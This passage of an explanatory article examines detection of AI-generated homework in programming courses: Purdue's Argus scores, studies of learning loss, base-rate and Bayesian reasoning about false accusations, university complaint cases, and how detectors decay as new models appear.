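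Whenever students test their homework on the university's server, the system saves a copy. Argus searches every copy for C features the course hasn't taught and for unusual style, including comments that mention a language model by name. It subtracts the count at the 10th percentile of the class from each feature's count, so a feature that almost everybody needs for the assignment adds little to the score. Features that staff have often seen in generated code count for more.

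The score also rises if a student finishes unusually fast or adds a lot of code at once, which Argus defines as at least 30 new lines at a rate of 15 or more per minute. A student who added 40 lines in two minutes would meet that definition.

For each semester, the table shows the average Argus score and the correlation between students' scores and their results in supervised paper exams. A negative correlation means that students with higher Argus scores tended to do worse in the exams.

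| Spring semester | Mean Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 (one exam only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

The low scores in 2020 and 2022 suggest that Argus flags little in programs written without a language model, at least by students of those years.

In 2026, staff also manually reviewed the work of the 300 students with the highest overall scores and anyone among the top 150 for a single assignment. Three reviewers judged each student independently, then met to decide together, and flagged a student only if they considered the evidence remarkably strong. They flagged 267 (46%) of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm exam. MOSS was finding only two or three cases per assignment that semester.

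The three reviewers each spent about eight hours on the review. They spent one and a half minutes on a typical student and five minutes or more on borderline cases. Without Argus, reading through a student's saved work took more than ten minutes.

The 46% is the share of students whom staff flagged for at least one of the 13 assignments, not the share of homework that a model wrote. It also depends on the reviewers' judgment, since Racovan and colleagues do not report how many students admitted using a model. The reviewers cleared four of the 150 students with the highest scores, in some cases because a sudden burst of code was text from the assignment itself, and in others because the student seemed to have programmed before. Nobody knows how many of the flagged students were also innocent.

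The reviewers could have estimated this by reviewing some work from 2022 mixed in with the rest, without knowing which it was, and counting how often they flagged it. They also saw Argus's indicators while deciding, so their agreement with Argus is not independent confirmation. They could also have undercounted, because they did not look at students with low scores and would have missed anyone who had removed the usual signs.

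### When did the rise begin?

Racovan and colleagues conclude from the low scores of 2023 and 2024 that AI-assisted work was not yet widespread in the course. But their method may have missed some of it, because they tuned Argus on the output of recent models. If the models of 2023 wrote C differently, Argus would give their code lower scores, and part of the jump in scores in 2025 and 2026 would come from the change in the models' style.

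Students' work changed earlier in other courses. Racovan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denzler and colleagues, in which 26% of submissions from the most recent run of an introductory course had many style anomalies. In *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs*, Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found a change starting in spring 2023 in a Carnegie Mellon University cloud computing course taken mostly by graduate students. The course bans AI help on individual projects, and one task stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, from autumn 2020 to spring 2025.

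Zhang and colleagues compared each student's successive submissions for that task. Between autumn 2022 and spring 2025, the average number of lines that students changed between submissions almost tripled. Final solutions also became longer, though nearly everyone was already getting full marks. The researchers suspect that the cause is language models, which tend to rewrite parts of a program that nobody asked them to change. This evidence is indirect, but it does not depend on the style of any particular model.

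Argus may also understate the most recent use. It gives less weight to features that are common in the class, so features typical of generated code count for less as more students submit it. The Purdue results are therefore better evidence that many students were using models by 2026 than of how quickly the practice spread.

By contrast, Yu found a steady rate at the University of Göttingen, where Yu's detector classified 20.13% of 44,258 student submissions since ChatGPT's release as generated. The course permits AI tools, so this rate does not measure cheating. The detector finds only about 75% of generated programs, so their true share would be about 27% if it never flagged student-written programs, and about 16% if it wrongly flagged 10% of them.

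### Higher grades where homework counts for more

If students use AI to do better homework, their grades should rise most in courses where homework counts for much of the grade. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this with 507,076 student enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses published just before ChatGPT's release to calculate what share of each course's tasks involved writing or coding, then compared how grades changed in courses with higher and lower shares.

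The headline estimate, a 13-percentage-point rise in the share of A grades in courses more exposed to AI, compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with one that has none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about 3 points. This is close to the raw change, from 44% A grades in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. In other courses, the estimated effect of exposure to AI was close to zero. If AI had helped students learn more, or if stronger students had moved into these courses, grades should also have risen in courses graded mostly on exams. Chirikov therefore concludes that AI was doing part of the students' work. Courses with many oral presentations, which AI cannot give for a student, showed no comparable increase.

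The study is weaker evidence about programming, because only about 7% of the courses had any coding tasks and the estimate for coding alone is imprecise. Some of the AI use was also probably allowed, since the university let each course set its own policy.

### What a drop in exam marks can prove

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, set a take-home midterm. The marks were suspiciously high, so he held the final exam under supervision. The 59 students who completed the course averaged 95.7 out of 100 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. Serrano concluded that at least 50 of the original 86 students had used AI on the midterm. Others attributed the drop in marks to a harder final or exam nerves.

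Topaz and Bahl (2026) tested these explanations in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*. A harder exam or general anxiety would lower most students' marks, but those who did best on the midterm should still tend to do best on the final. This is why *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) measures both the gap between homework and exam marks and the correlation between them. If every student scores 20 points lower on the exam than on homework, the gap is 20 points but the correlation is still perfect.

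At Brown, the correlation between midterm and final scores was only 0.06, so the midterm was almost useless for predicting who would do well on the final. In Topaz and Bahl's simulations of the innocent explanations, the correlation was usually between 0.4 and 0.7. They also cite a study of about 2,000 students from before the spread of AI assistants, which found a correlation of 0.59 between unsupervised and supervised results.

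Cheating could have caused this, but so could a final that tested quite different knowledge and skills. Topaz and Bahl emphasise that we cannot tell from the scores which students used AI or how many did. Programming courses call for similar caution, because students do their homework with a compiler and automatic tests but may take the exam on paper. Some may do worse in the exam because they rely on the compiler to find their mistakes.

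### Do students who delegate learn less?

At Purdue, the flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams in spring 2026, compared with 73.5% for the others. The average fell from 69.4% for students with one flagged assignment to 65.0% for those with two, 59.0% for those with five and 54.4% for those with eight or more. Students who dropped out after the first midterm had higher Argus scores than those who stayed, 19.5 compared with 11.4.

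Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on models do not learn to program independently. This makes sense, because they miss the practice homework is meant to give them. But students who are already struggling have more reason to delegate, and they would probably do worse in exams even if they did all their own homework. The Purdue analysis does not control for what students could do when they started the course.

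In 2026, the correlation between Argus scores and exam results was almost the same for the first midterm (−0.518) and the second (−0.522), which suggests that earlier ability matters. If delegation were the main cause and its effects built up over the semester, the correlation should have become stronger. This is only a hint, because students may have missed a lot of practice before the first midterm, and the Argus score also includes later homework.

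Students' preparation also affects how they use AI. *Novice Learners of Programming and Generative AI* describes a first-semester course at Nuremberg Tech in Germany where the failure rate had doubled to about 50% in winter 2023/24. In a pilot study, students used AI tools differently depending on how much programming education they already had. Comparing heavy and light users therefore partly means comparing students who started with different skills.

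Chen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by taking account of students' marks in the first supervised exam, in week six. They fitted this equation:

final exam = *α* + *β* × first exam − *γ* × share of homework answers with markers

The share runs from 0 to 1 and covers the homework between the two exams. *γ* is how many points lower a student's predicted final mark would be if all of that homework had markers instead of none. It was 47 in autumn 2022 and 36 in spring 2023. So if two students had the same first exam mark, a student with markers in 10% of their answers would have a predicted final mark about four or five points lower than a student with none.

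This is better evidence of learning loss than a simple correlation, but it does not prove that copying causes the loss. A student who falls ill or loses interest in week eight may copy more homework and do worse in the final, without the copying being the main cause. The markers also miss some copied work, so Chen and colleagues expect their values of *γ* to be too high.

The difference between the two semesters could be due to chance, so the study provides no evidence that copying from ChatGPT is worse for learning than copying from Chegg. By contrast, *CheatGPT?* (2025) found that in a first-semester course with more than 800 students, those who had a model write their homework code did significantly worse in the exam. The association with lower exam scores was weaker for students who copied in traditional ways and for those who asked a model questions or had it debug their own code.

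*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) studied a course that openly allowed AI and found no meaningful linear relationship between how much AI students said they used and their scores on assignments, quizzes or the course as a whole. The students took written quizzes about their homework, which gave them a reason to understand the code they submitted. However, the result depends on self-reported AI use, and a linear measure could miss harm that affected only the heaviest users.

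### What experiments show

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) randomly assigned 59 computing students at UNSW in Sydney to use either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, so that weaker students couldn't choose the AI group. They adjusted the assignment to balance the groups by gender, and analysed the results of 55 students. The students solved three beginners' tasks in C, then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

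| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The two groups forgot at about the same rate over the 48 hours. This suggests that the ChatGPT users took in less while working, which fits the idea that they missed useful practice. But the test included questions about details of the submitted solutions, so it does not directly measure whether the students could write a new program.

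In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin at Anthropic, software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI help. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a test, according to The Decoder's *The AI coding tutor paradox grows*. A few of them delegated all the coding to the AI and averaged 39%. They chose to work that way, so their especially low score may again reflect the kind of developers they were as well as the effect of delegating.

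Other experiments found no harm to learning, but little benefit. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* compared three groups at the Technical University of Munich. One used an AI tutor that gave hints but no full solutions, another had unrestricted use of ChatGPT, and the third had only ordinary web resources. Both AI groups scored higher on the programming exercises but did not gain a better understanding of concepts or code.

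*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants. On average, students who had learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.47. The true average could therefore be a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain.

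That average combines different situations. Three of the ten studies also let the AI group use AI in the exam, and results depended significantly on whether this was allowed. Those three don't show what students can do alone. Many of the studies also tested AI as part of the teaching, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when students secretly submit a model's answers.

AI can help people learn in some settings. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments on learning with AI. In one, a group that had studied with ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam taken without it. In another, neither guided nor unrestricted use of AI changed exam results, although students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

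None of the programming experiments described here had students delegate a whole semester of homework, as some Purdue students may have done. The closest evidence comes from a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which followed 26,811 students in Chinese secondary schools for 30 months. The Decoder reports that after students began using AI, their homework marks rose by 18%, but their marks in closed-book exams had fallen by 20% after six months. The researchers did not decide who would use AI, so some of the fall may have other causes, and the results may not carry over to programming courses. Still, the estimated loss is large, and it lasted until the students' entrance exams.

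## When is a flag strong enough to accuse a student?

A detector's flag alone is rarely enough to accuse a student. The chance that it is right depends on how many classmates submitted generated code, which the teacher doesn't know, and detectors tend to wrongly flag the same students repeatedly. Other evidence can strengthen the case if it isn't prone to the same errors as the detector.

### The same detector in three classes

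Suppose 600 students submit an assignment, and the teacher uses a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table shows the results for three base rates.

| Share of class submitting generated code | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 243 | 7 | 97% |
| 5% | 27 | 11 | 70% |
| 1% | 5 | 12 | 31% |

In each of these classes, an honest student has a 2% chance of being flagged. A flag looks much more convincing in the first class only because more of her classmates cheated.

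The first row is close to the 46% of students whom Purdue staff flagged, but that figure covers 13 assignments, so the share for a single assignment was probably lower. The second row is close to the share of students who admit cheating with AI. According to the Miami Herald, a spring 2024 survey covered more than 95,000 students at 20 US public research universities. About two-thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9% of those users said they had cheated with it, or about 6% of all students. However, the survey covered every subject, and AI use has grown since.

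A teacher who knows the detector's error rates can estimate the base rate from the number of flags. If the detector flags 38 of the 600 students, a false positive rate of 2% implies that about 27 of the flags are right. But if the false positive rate is really 5%, only about eight are right. Few teachers could rule out a rate of 5%. If a detector flags four of 200 programs from before ChatGPT, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%.

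The precision a teacher should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If she thinks that punishing an honest student is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, she should act only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. With the error rates in the table, a flag alone would meet that standard in the first class but not in the second.

University panels may use a lower standard. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) is the ombudsman for higher education students in England and Wales. Its *Casework note* on AI and academic misconduct describes universities deciding cases "on the balance of probability", which means that guilt is more likely than not. Taken literally, a precision of 70% meets this standard, but a panel that found all 38 flagged students guilty would punish 11 honest ones. A panel that relied on the 70% alone would also not be weighing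 the detector's report against other evidence, as the OIA asks universities to do.

### Thirteen chances of a mistake

An honest student who submits 13 assignments has a 0.98¹³, or about 77%, chance of getting no flags, and so about a 23% chance of getting at least one. If 570 of the 600 students are honest, about 132 of them will get at least one flag during the semester.

Even a very low error rate produces many wrong flags across a whole university. In *Accused*, Gorichanaz (2023) gives the example of a commercial detector with an advertised false positive rate of 0.02%. At a university with 20,000 students who each submit 20 assignments, it would produce 80 false accusations.

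The 23% figure depends on errors being independent, meaning that a wrong flag on one assignment doesn't make another more likely. Often they aren't, because students keep their habits. Someone who puts a comment above every line in week two will probably still do it in week nine.

Suppose 10% of the honest students have a habit that raises their false positive rate to 11%, while the rate for everyone else is 1%. The average is still 2%. The next table compares the two cases for the 570 honest students.

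| | Independent errors | Errors linked to habits |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one flag | 132 | 107 |
| Three or more flags | 1 | 10 |

When a detector's errors are linked to students' habits, fewer honest students are flagged at all, but about ten times as many are flagged three or more times. A teacher would naturally treat three flags as much stronger evidence than one, and these students would have the most trouble defending themselves.

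*Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a case from the OIA's records. A university penalised a student with autism after detection software flagged a piece of work, then cleared the student when it reconsidered. The same software had flagged one of the student's earlier submissions, and the university had found that one entirely human-written too.

### Adding a second piece of evidence

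Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a teacher's mind. To get the updated odds that a submission is generated, the teacher multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears with generated work than with honest work.

If 5% of the class submit generated code, the odds that any one student did so are 1 to 19. The detector flags 90% of generated work and 2% of honest work, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 45. Multiplying the original odds by 45 gives 45 to 19, or the 70% probability in the table.

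If the teacher runs a second detector with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, she can multiply the odds by 45 again. The probability that a student flagged by both detectors cheated is then 99%. About 24 of the 27 guilty students would get both flags, and probably none of the 11 honest ones would.

But if both detectors react to the same habit, such as commenting on every line, the second one may flag the same 38 students. Its flags then add no information, so the probability is still 70%. This is a realistic concern, because in *AICD Bench* quite different kinds of detectors wrongly flagged some of the same human-written programs.

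Using several detectors can weaken the evidence. If a teacher runs five, each with a false positive rate of 2%, and acts on a flag from any of them, an honest student's risk of being flagged rises to almost 10% if the errors are independent. Running one detector several times can have a similar effect. *The Case Against AI Detectors*, from Bowdoin's Hastings Initiative, cites research in which detectors often gave the same text very different scores on repeated runs.

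An interview gives the teacher a different kind of evidence, but it may be weaker than she expects. In the Finnish study of beginners, about a third of the students struggled to explain code they had written themselves. If two-thirds of students who submit generated code also struggle, a poor explanation has a likelihood ratio of only 2. It would raise a 70% probability that the code was generated to 83%, while a good explanation would lower that 70% to 54%. The evidence is even weaker if weeks have passed, since honest students forget their code too.

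The OIA recommends that universities consider several kinds of evidence and give the student a chance to respond to each. They should ask for notes and drafts, explain what they think a file's metadata shows, and say which earlier work they are using for comparison. This also makes the university more likely to find evidence in the student's favour, which a teacher who is only trying to confirm a flag may never look for.

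Some evidence is strong enough to justify an accusation without a detector, such as the individual assignment versions that University of Auckland staff found on Chegg. A student can also inspect and dispute such evidence.

### Which honest students get flagged?

Experienced programmers in introductory courses risk being wrongly suspected of cheating. At Purdue, the reviewers cleared some students who had very high scores but seemed to have programmed before. In the stop-sign study, both teachers wrongly suspected a student who had used fairly advanced techniques.

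An experienced student may write polished code quickly and with few corrections. The finished code and the keystroke log can then look like two separate signs of cheating, when both only reflect the student's skill. Before teachers count pieces of evidence separately, they should consider whether a single explanation could account for all of them.

Students repeating a course have a similar problem. A student might paste in her own solution from last year and submit it after a few changes. The log would show a large insertion and little working time, and a similarity checker might match the program with one in the archive. Some courses forbid students to reuse their own work, but doing so is a different offence from submitting generated code.

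The evidence about second-language students comes from tests on prose, not code. Stanford University researchers tested seven detectors and found that they wrongly flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as generated, but were almost always right about essays by native speakers. Aformeziem explains that second-language writers tend to use shorter sentences and less varied vocabulary, which detectors associate with machine-written text. The test included only 91 essays by non-native speakers (Goldbach, 2026, *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*), and the detectors are now several years old.

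That figure shouldn't be applied to programs, where there is less room for this bias because a `for` loop looks the same whatever language the student speaks at home. Comments and variable names are an exception, and some code detectors rely heavily on them. Researchers still need to measure how often these detectors flag second-language students.

Interviews may also put these students at a disadvantage. Someone who understands her program well may explain it badly in her second language, especially when she is nervous. The OIA advises universities to consider whether their assumptions about AI use are biased against students who are disabled, communicate differently or have a different first language.

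### What universities do with flags

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, October 2026) described this as a trend in the United States. According to Aformeziem, UCLA and UC San Diego dropped them in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Waterloo's reasons were that Turnitin's detector was unreliable and could lead to wrongful accusations.

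*Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that many institutions still treat detection scores as evidence in misconduct cases, and that some have set a score above which they may take disciplinary action. A fixed threshold is a poor rule because the same score is weaker evidence in a class where cheating is rare than in one where it is common. A detector's performance can also change within a semester as companies update their models, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky.

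England's regulator, the Office for Students, has advised against relying on detection. *Making AI work for students* (2026), its report with the sector body Advance HE, concludes that detection tools don't identify AI use reliably. It adds that universities usually can't prove whether a student has followed their AI policy, and that students are often unsure what the policy allows. The report draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff and on existing studies, so it is better evidence of what universities experience than of how well any particular detector works.

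McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, interprets the report to mean that detection is a "dead-end strategy" for deterring students and for dealing with cases afterwards.

Most of this debate is about essays. A university may switch off Turnitin's AI detector while its computing department still uses MOSS, records keystrokes or trains its own classifier on past coursework. Those methods have different error rates, and the evidence against prose detectors doesn't show that the methods used for code are equally unreliable. But the OIA's principles apply to all kinds of academic misconduct, so a department that relies on a flag for code still has to prove its case.

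### When students challenge the evidence

In July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six complaints about AI, according to Library Learning Space (2025). Aformeziem counts four that involved students accused of misconduct, and the OIA wholly or partly upheld three of those.

A student who was not a native English speaker told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession of paraphrasing with AI. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

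Another university did not show an international student the evidence before the interview or let the student submit mitigating evidence in writing. It also dismissed the student's use of the writing assistant Grammarly without explaining why. The OIA upheld the student's complaint in full. These universities lost largely because of how they handled the cases, so the decisions don't establish that the students did not use AI or that a detector's report can never count as evidence.

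Universities have run into similar trouble in court. In March 2026, the law firm Steptoe warned in *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* that recent cases had shown the risks of relying too heavily on detectors, though it still considers them useful. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, says that a university could once show a panel the copied paragraph and its publication date, whereas a detector gives a number that the university can't explain.

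No UK statute sets out how universities should handle these cases, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI in universities*. The article argues that denying students a fair chance to challenge the evidence could breach their right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights.

These disputes provide little guidance on how a court would treat a flag on a program. A match with a classmate's code should be easier to defend than a classifier's score, because the panel can read both programs. A keystroke log is somewhere in between, because the panel can see that 143 characters appeared at once but still has to decide where they came from.

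### What an accusation does to a student

Gorichanaz studied 49 Reddit threads posted between December 2022 and June 2023 by college students in disputes over AI use. The student claimed to be innocent in 38 of them and admitted using ChatGPT in the other 11. Most of the assignments were essays.

Gorichanaz concludes that 78% of the students were falsely accused, but this figure relies on the students' own accounts. Innocent students may also be more likely than guilty ones to ask strangers for help. The study can't show how often accusations are wrong, but it is good evidence of how students experience them.

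Most of the teachers had asked to meet about a high detection score, and the students generally took this as an accusation. They prepared as if for a trial, collecting notes and version histories and looking for proof that detectors make mistakes. Some said the accusation had damaged their relationship with the teacher. Others advised recording the screen during future assignments, although several people disliked having to give up their privacy to prove their innocence.

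Some teachers used very poor evidence. Six of the posts mentioned a teacher who used ChatGPT itself as the detector, and five mentioned teachers who used several detectors. One student reported that a professor told the class to check their work with a detector and rewrite it until it passed.

A formal investigation can be even harder on students. Gorichanaz cites a 2020 study by Pitt and colleagues of students suspected of contract cheating. Both those who had cheated and those who had not described the process as one of the most difficult experiences of their lives. They kept the investigation secret where they could, and it damaged their reputation with classmates and staff.

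Fear of an accusation also affects students who are never accused. In a British poll, 75% of students who used AI felt some stress about being wrongly flagged (81% of international students and 74% of domestic ones), according to FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* reports that students who had used AI only a few times worried more about being accused than regular users did.

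### Start a conversation or enforce the rule?

Several researchers who build or study detection tools, including Davalos and Zhang, Horváth and Dickey, think a flag should lead to a conversation rather than a penalty. This limits the harm of a wrong flag, because the student can show her drafts or explain where a block of code came from. Meeting with every flagged student is also practical when flags are rare. Fifteen-minute meetings would take less than ten hours in the class with 38 flags, but more than 60 hours in the class with 250.

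The Reddit study suggests that these meetings are riskier for students than they sound. What a student says in a meeting can also become evidence, as it did when one told a misconduct panel about looking up synonyms. The OIA wants universities to tell students in writing what they may have done wrong and to give them the evidence in advance. Giving this notice amounts to an accusation, but without it the student loses protection. One solution would be to agree that nothing the student says in the first meeting can be used against her.

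The opposing view is that an unenforced rule is unfair to the students who follow it. They spend hours on homework that classmates finish in minutes with AI, and may still get lower marks. McVitty notes that students suspect their peers of benefiting from AI and worry about declaring their own use. In *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026), one student said that AI might undermine all the effort she put into her coursework.

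Enforcement was already patchy before ChatGPT. Gorichanaz cites research suggesting that 40% or more of teachers had ignored cheating they had detected, partly because it was hard to prove and they feared legal trouble. Reddit users advised accused students to "deny, deny", whether or not they had cheated. If a penalty depends on a confession, a student who admits cheating may be worse off than one who follows this advice.

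Wrongful accusations are also easier to see than this kind of unfairness, because a wrongly accused student can complain to an ombudsman. Students have nobody to complain to when their honest B looks worse next to a classmate's generated A.

The argument for enforcement is strongest where many students cheat, because flags are also more likely to be right there. In the class where 45% submit generated code, a teacher who acted on every flag would catch 243 students but also punish seven innocent ones. She would need good evidence that cheating was that common, such as a comparison with supervised exams. In the class where 5% submit generated code, the same policy would punish two honest students for every five who cheated.

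Unpunished cheating also hurts honest students more when homework counts for more of the grade. Homework makes up half the grade in the Georgia Tech course, so a generated solution can give a student a large advantage. If it made up only a tenth, a missed case would do the other students little harm, and a teacher would have less reason to punish anyone on doubtful evidence.

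## Does either side gain a lasting advantage?

The calculations so far treat a detector's error rates as fixed, but those rates change when students switch to a new model or learn what the detector looks for. Teachers can usually restore the detector's accuracy by retraining it, until the next change. Repeated retraining is more work for teachers than adapting is for students. On tasks where students and models write nearly the same code, retraining will not make a detector reliable.

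### The detector moves first

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) describes detection as a game in which the detector's developer has to move first. Once the developer releases a detector, evaders can respond to that fixed version. The developer must then find and label examples of the new text and retrain the detector, which gives evaders a new fixed version to respond to.

The researchers played several rounds of this game with scientific abstracts, using an AI agent as the evader. Pangram, a commercial detector, detected 96% of the ordinary generated abstracts but only 27% of disguised ones. The researchers also trained their own detector and retrained it after each round on all the disguised text so far. In the last round, it detected only 49% of the generated text. Retraining did make evasion harder, since the agent needed more attempts in later rounds, but it didn't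 stop it.

In a programming course, the teacher might check for a list of suspicious features, such as the one Argus uses at Purdue. Students who learn what is on the list can avoid those features, although at Purdue they would have to do so in every saved copy. The list is also hard to keep secret, because a fair procedure requires the teacher to show accused students the evidence, and they can tell their friends.

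### How quickly do detectors decay?

A detector can also stop working when nobody is trying to evade it, because a new model writes differently. The best measurements of this come from prose rather than code. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on different selections of these versions and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

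| Training data | Text tested | Share caught |
|---|---|---:|
| The same version | All 23 versions (median) | 99.9% |
| Earlier versions from the same company | 18 of the 20 later versions (median) | 95.4% |
| Earlier OpenAI versions | GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier Meta versions | Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 only | GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version | At most 0.6% |

These detectors kept working through most new model releases but failed suddenly, not gradually, at two of them, GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The vocabulary of these two models differed most from that of earlier models by the same company. If a teacher retrains a detector once a year, it could therefore work all year or fail in the second week.

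Detectors trained only on the newest models can also miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the abstracts GPT-4 wrote, so a student using an old model could evade them.

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering every version. Running all 23 detectors side by side caught nearly all the generated abstracts, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human ones, a rate that would flag about 24 students in an honest class of 200. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the versions wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

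Commercial detectors have the same difficulty. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts in this study, but missed 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Ren and colleagues found that Pangram recognised only 34% of abstracts by GPT-5.4 when that model came out on 5 March 2026. It did much better after an update in May, but by then most American spring semesters were over or ending. In its own tests at the time, Pangram detected 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts, so the result also depends on the texts and on how people prompt the model.

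### Decay in code detectors

There is less evidence for code. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 7.8 million commits (saved changes to a program, each with a short descriptive message). They removed explicit signatures such as "co-authored by Claude" and trained detectors to recognise commits by coding agents.

A detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen machine-written item than to a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUROC of 0.83 on GitHub Copilot's commits in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026. By August it was back at 0.78, although nobody had updated it.

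This is probably because fewer of Copilot's commits followed a standard message template during those months. Adding another year of training data raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.75 for Claude Code but produced no clear gain for Copilot.

These results are weak evidence about homework, because most of the signal came from the length and wording of the commit messages, and beginners usually submit only code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size and used only the code, their detector performed close to chance.

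*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports that two dedicated code detectors labeled nearly every program machine-written, including those written by people. Despite its title, the study doesn't show that the detectors became less accurate with age, because the generated programs came from old systems such as StarCoder and an early ChatGPT, and there were only 18 human programs. The detectors may have mislabeled the human programs because that kind of code was unfamiliar to them, a problem many detectors also had in *AICD Bench*.

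New models aren't necessarily harder to detect than old ones. *LLMTrace* (2025) found slightly better detection of newer models, probably because the detector's training data covered them better. Detection seems to depend on whether the detector was trained on similar text, not on how advanced the model is.

### Honest work changes too

New generated text is easy to collect, but it is hard to find recent work that was certainly written by a person. Ren and colleagues point out that text from before ChatGPT becomes less representative every year, while more recent text may have been generated by a model.

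Researchers estimated how the passage of time affects detection by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. A detector trained on abstracts from that year correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010, but only 73% of those from 2020. Another common method estimated that 15% of the sentences from 2020 were generated, when the true figure was essentially zero.

Code may change faster than scientific prose, because courses change and students who learn from a model's explanations may pick up its habits. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commit messages have become longer, and so more like those written by agents. If students increasingly write like models, a detector trained on submissions from 2021 will wrongly flag more of their own work, even if it still catches every generated program.

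### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that every detector's performance has a limit that depends on how much human and model output differ.

Suppose an exercise has only three solutions, and students and a model choose them with these probabilities:

| Solution | Students | Model |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 80% |
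| B | 30% | 15% |
| C | 10% | 5% |

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap, over all sets of programs, between how often the model writes a program in the set and how often students do. Here TV is 0.2, the gap for solution A. TV is 0 when students and the model write each program equally often, and 1 when they never write the same program.

A detector that flags everyone who submits solution A catches 80% of the generated programs, but also flags 60% of the honest ones. No other rule gives a larger gap between the two rates. The programs that a detector flags are themselves a set of programs, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Adding up this limit over all possible false positive rates gives the result that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

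AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the maximum is 0.68. The best detector in the example reaches only 0.60, because the formula gives a ceiling that some tasks don't allow a detector to reach. A teacher may find the last column of this table more useful:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most generated programs a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
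| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

In the earlier example, 30 students in a class of 600 submit generated code. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would flag about six of those 30 students and about six honest ones.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the distance is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and support this with artificial data and with GPT-2 models of different sizes. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which seem to have a more recognisable style.

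A detector's measured results give a lower bound on the distance. If it catches 97.4% of a model's abstracts and wrongly flags 1%, TV is at least 0.96. Nakajima and Mizuno got the 97.4% figure for Muse-Glimmer, the newest model they tested, with a detector trained on its output. The Riverside detector's near-perfect scores imply a similarly large distance for the assignments and prompts in its tests. Detectors therefore fail on new models because they haven't learned the new differences yet, not because of the theoretical limit.

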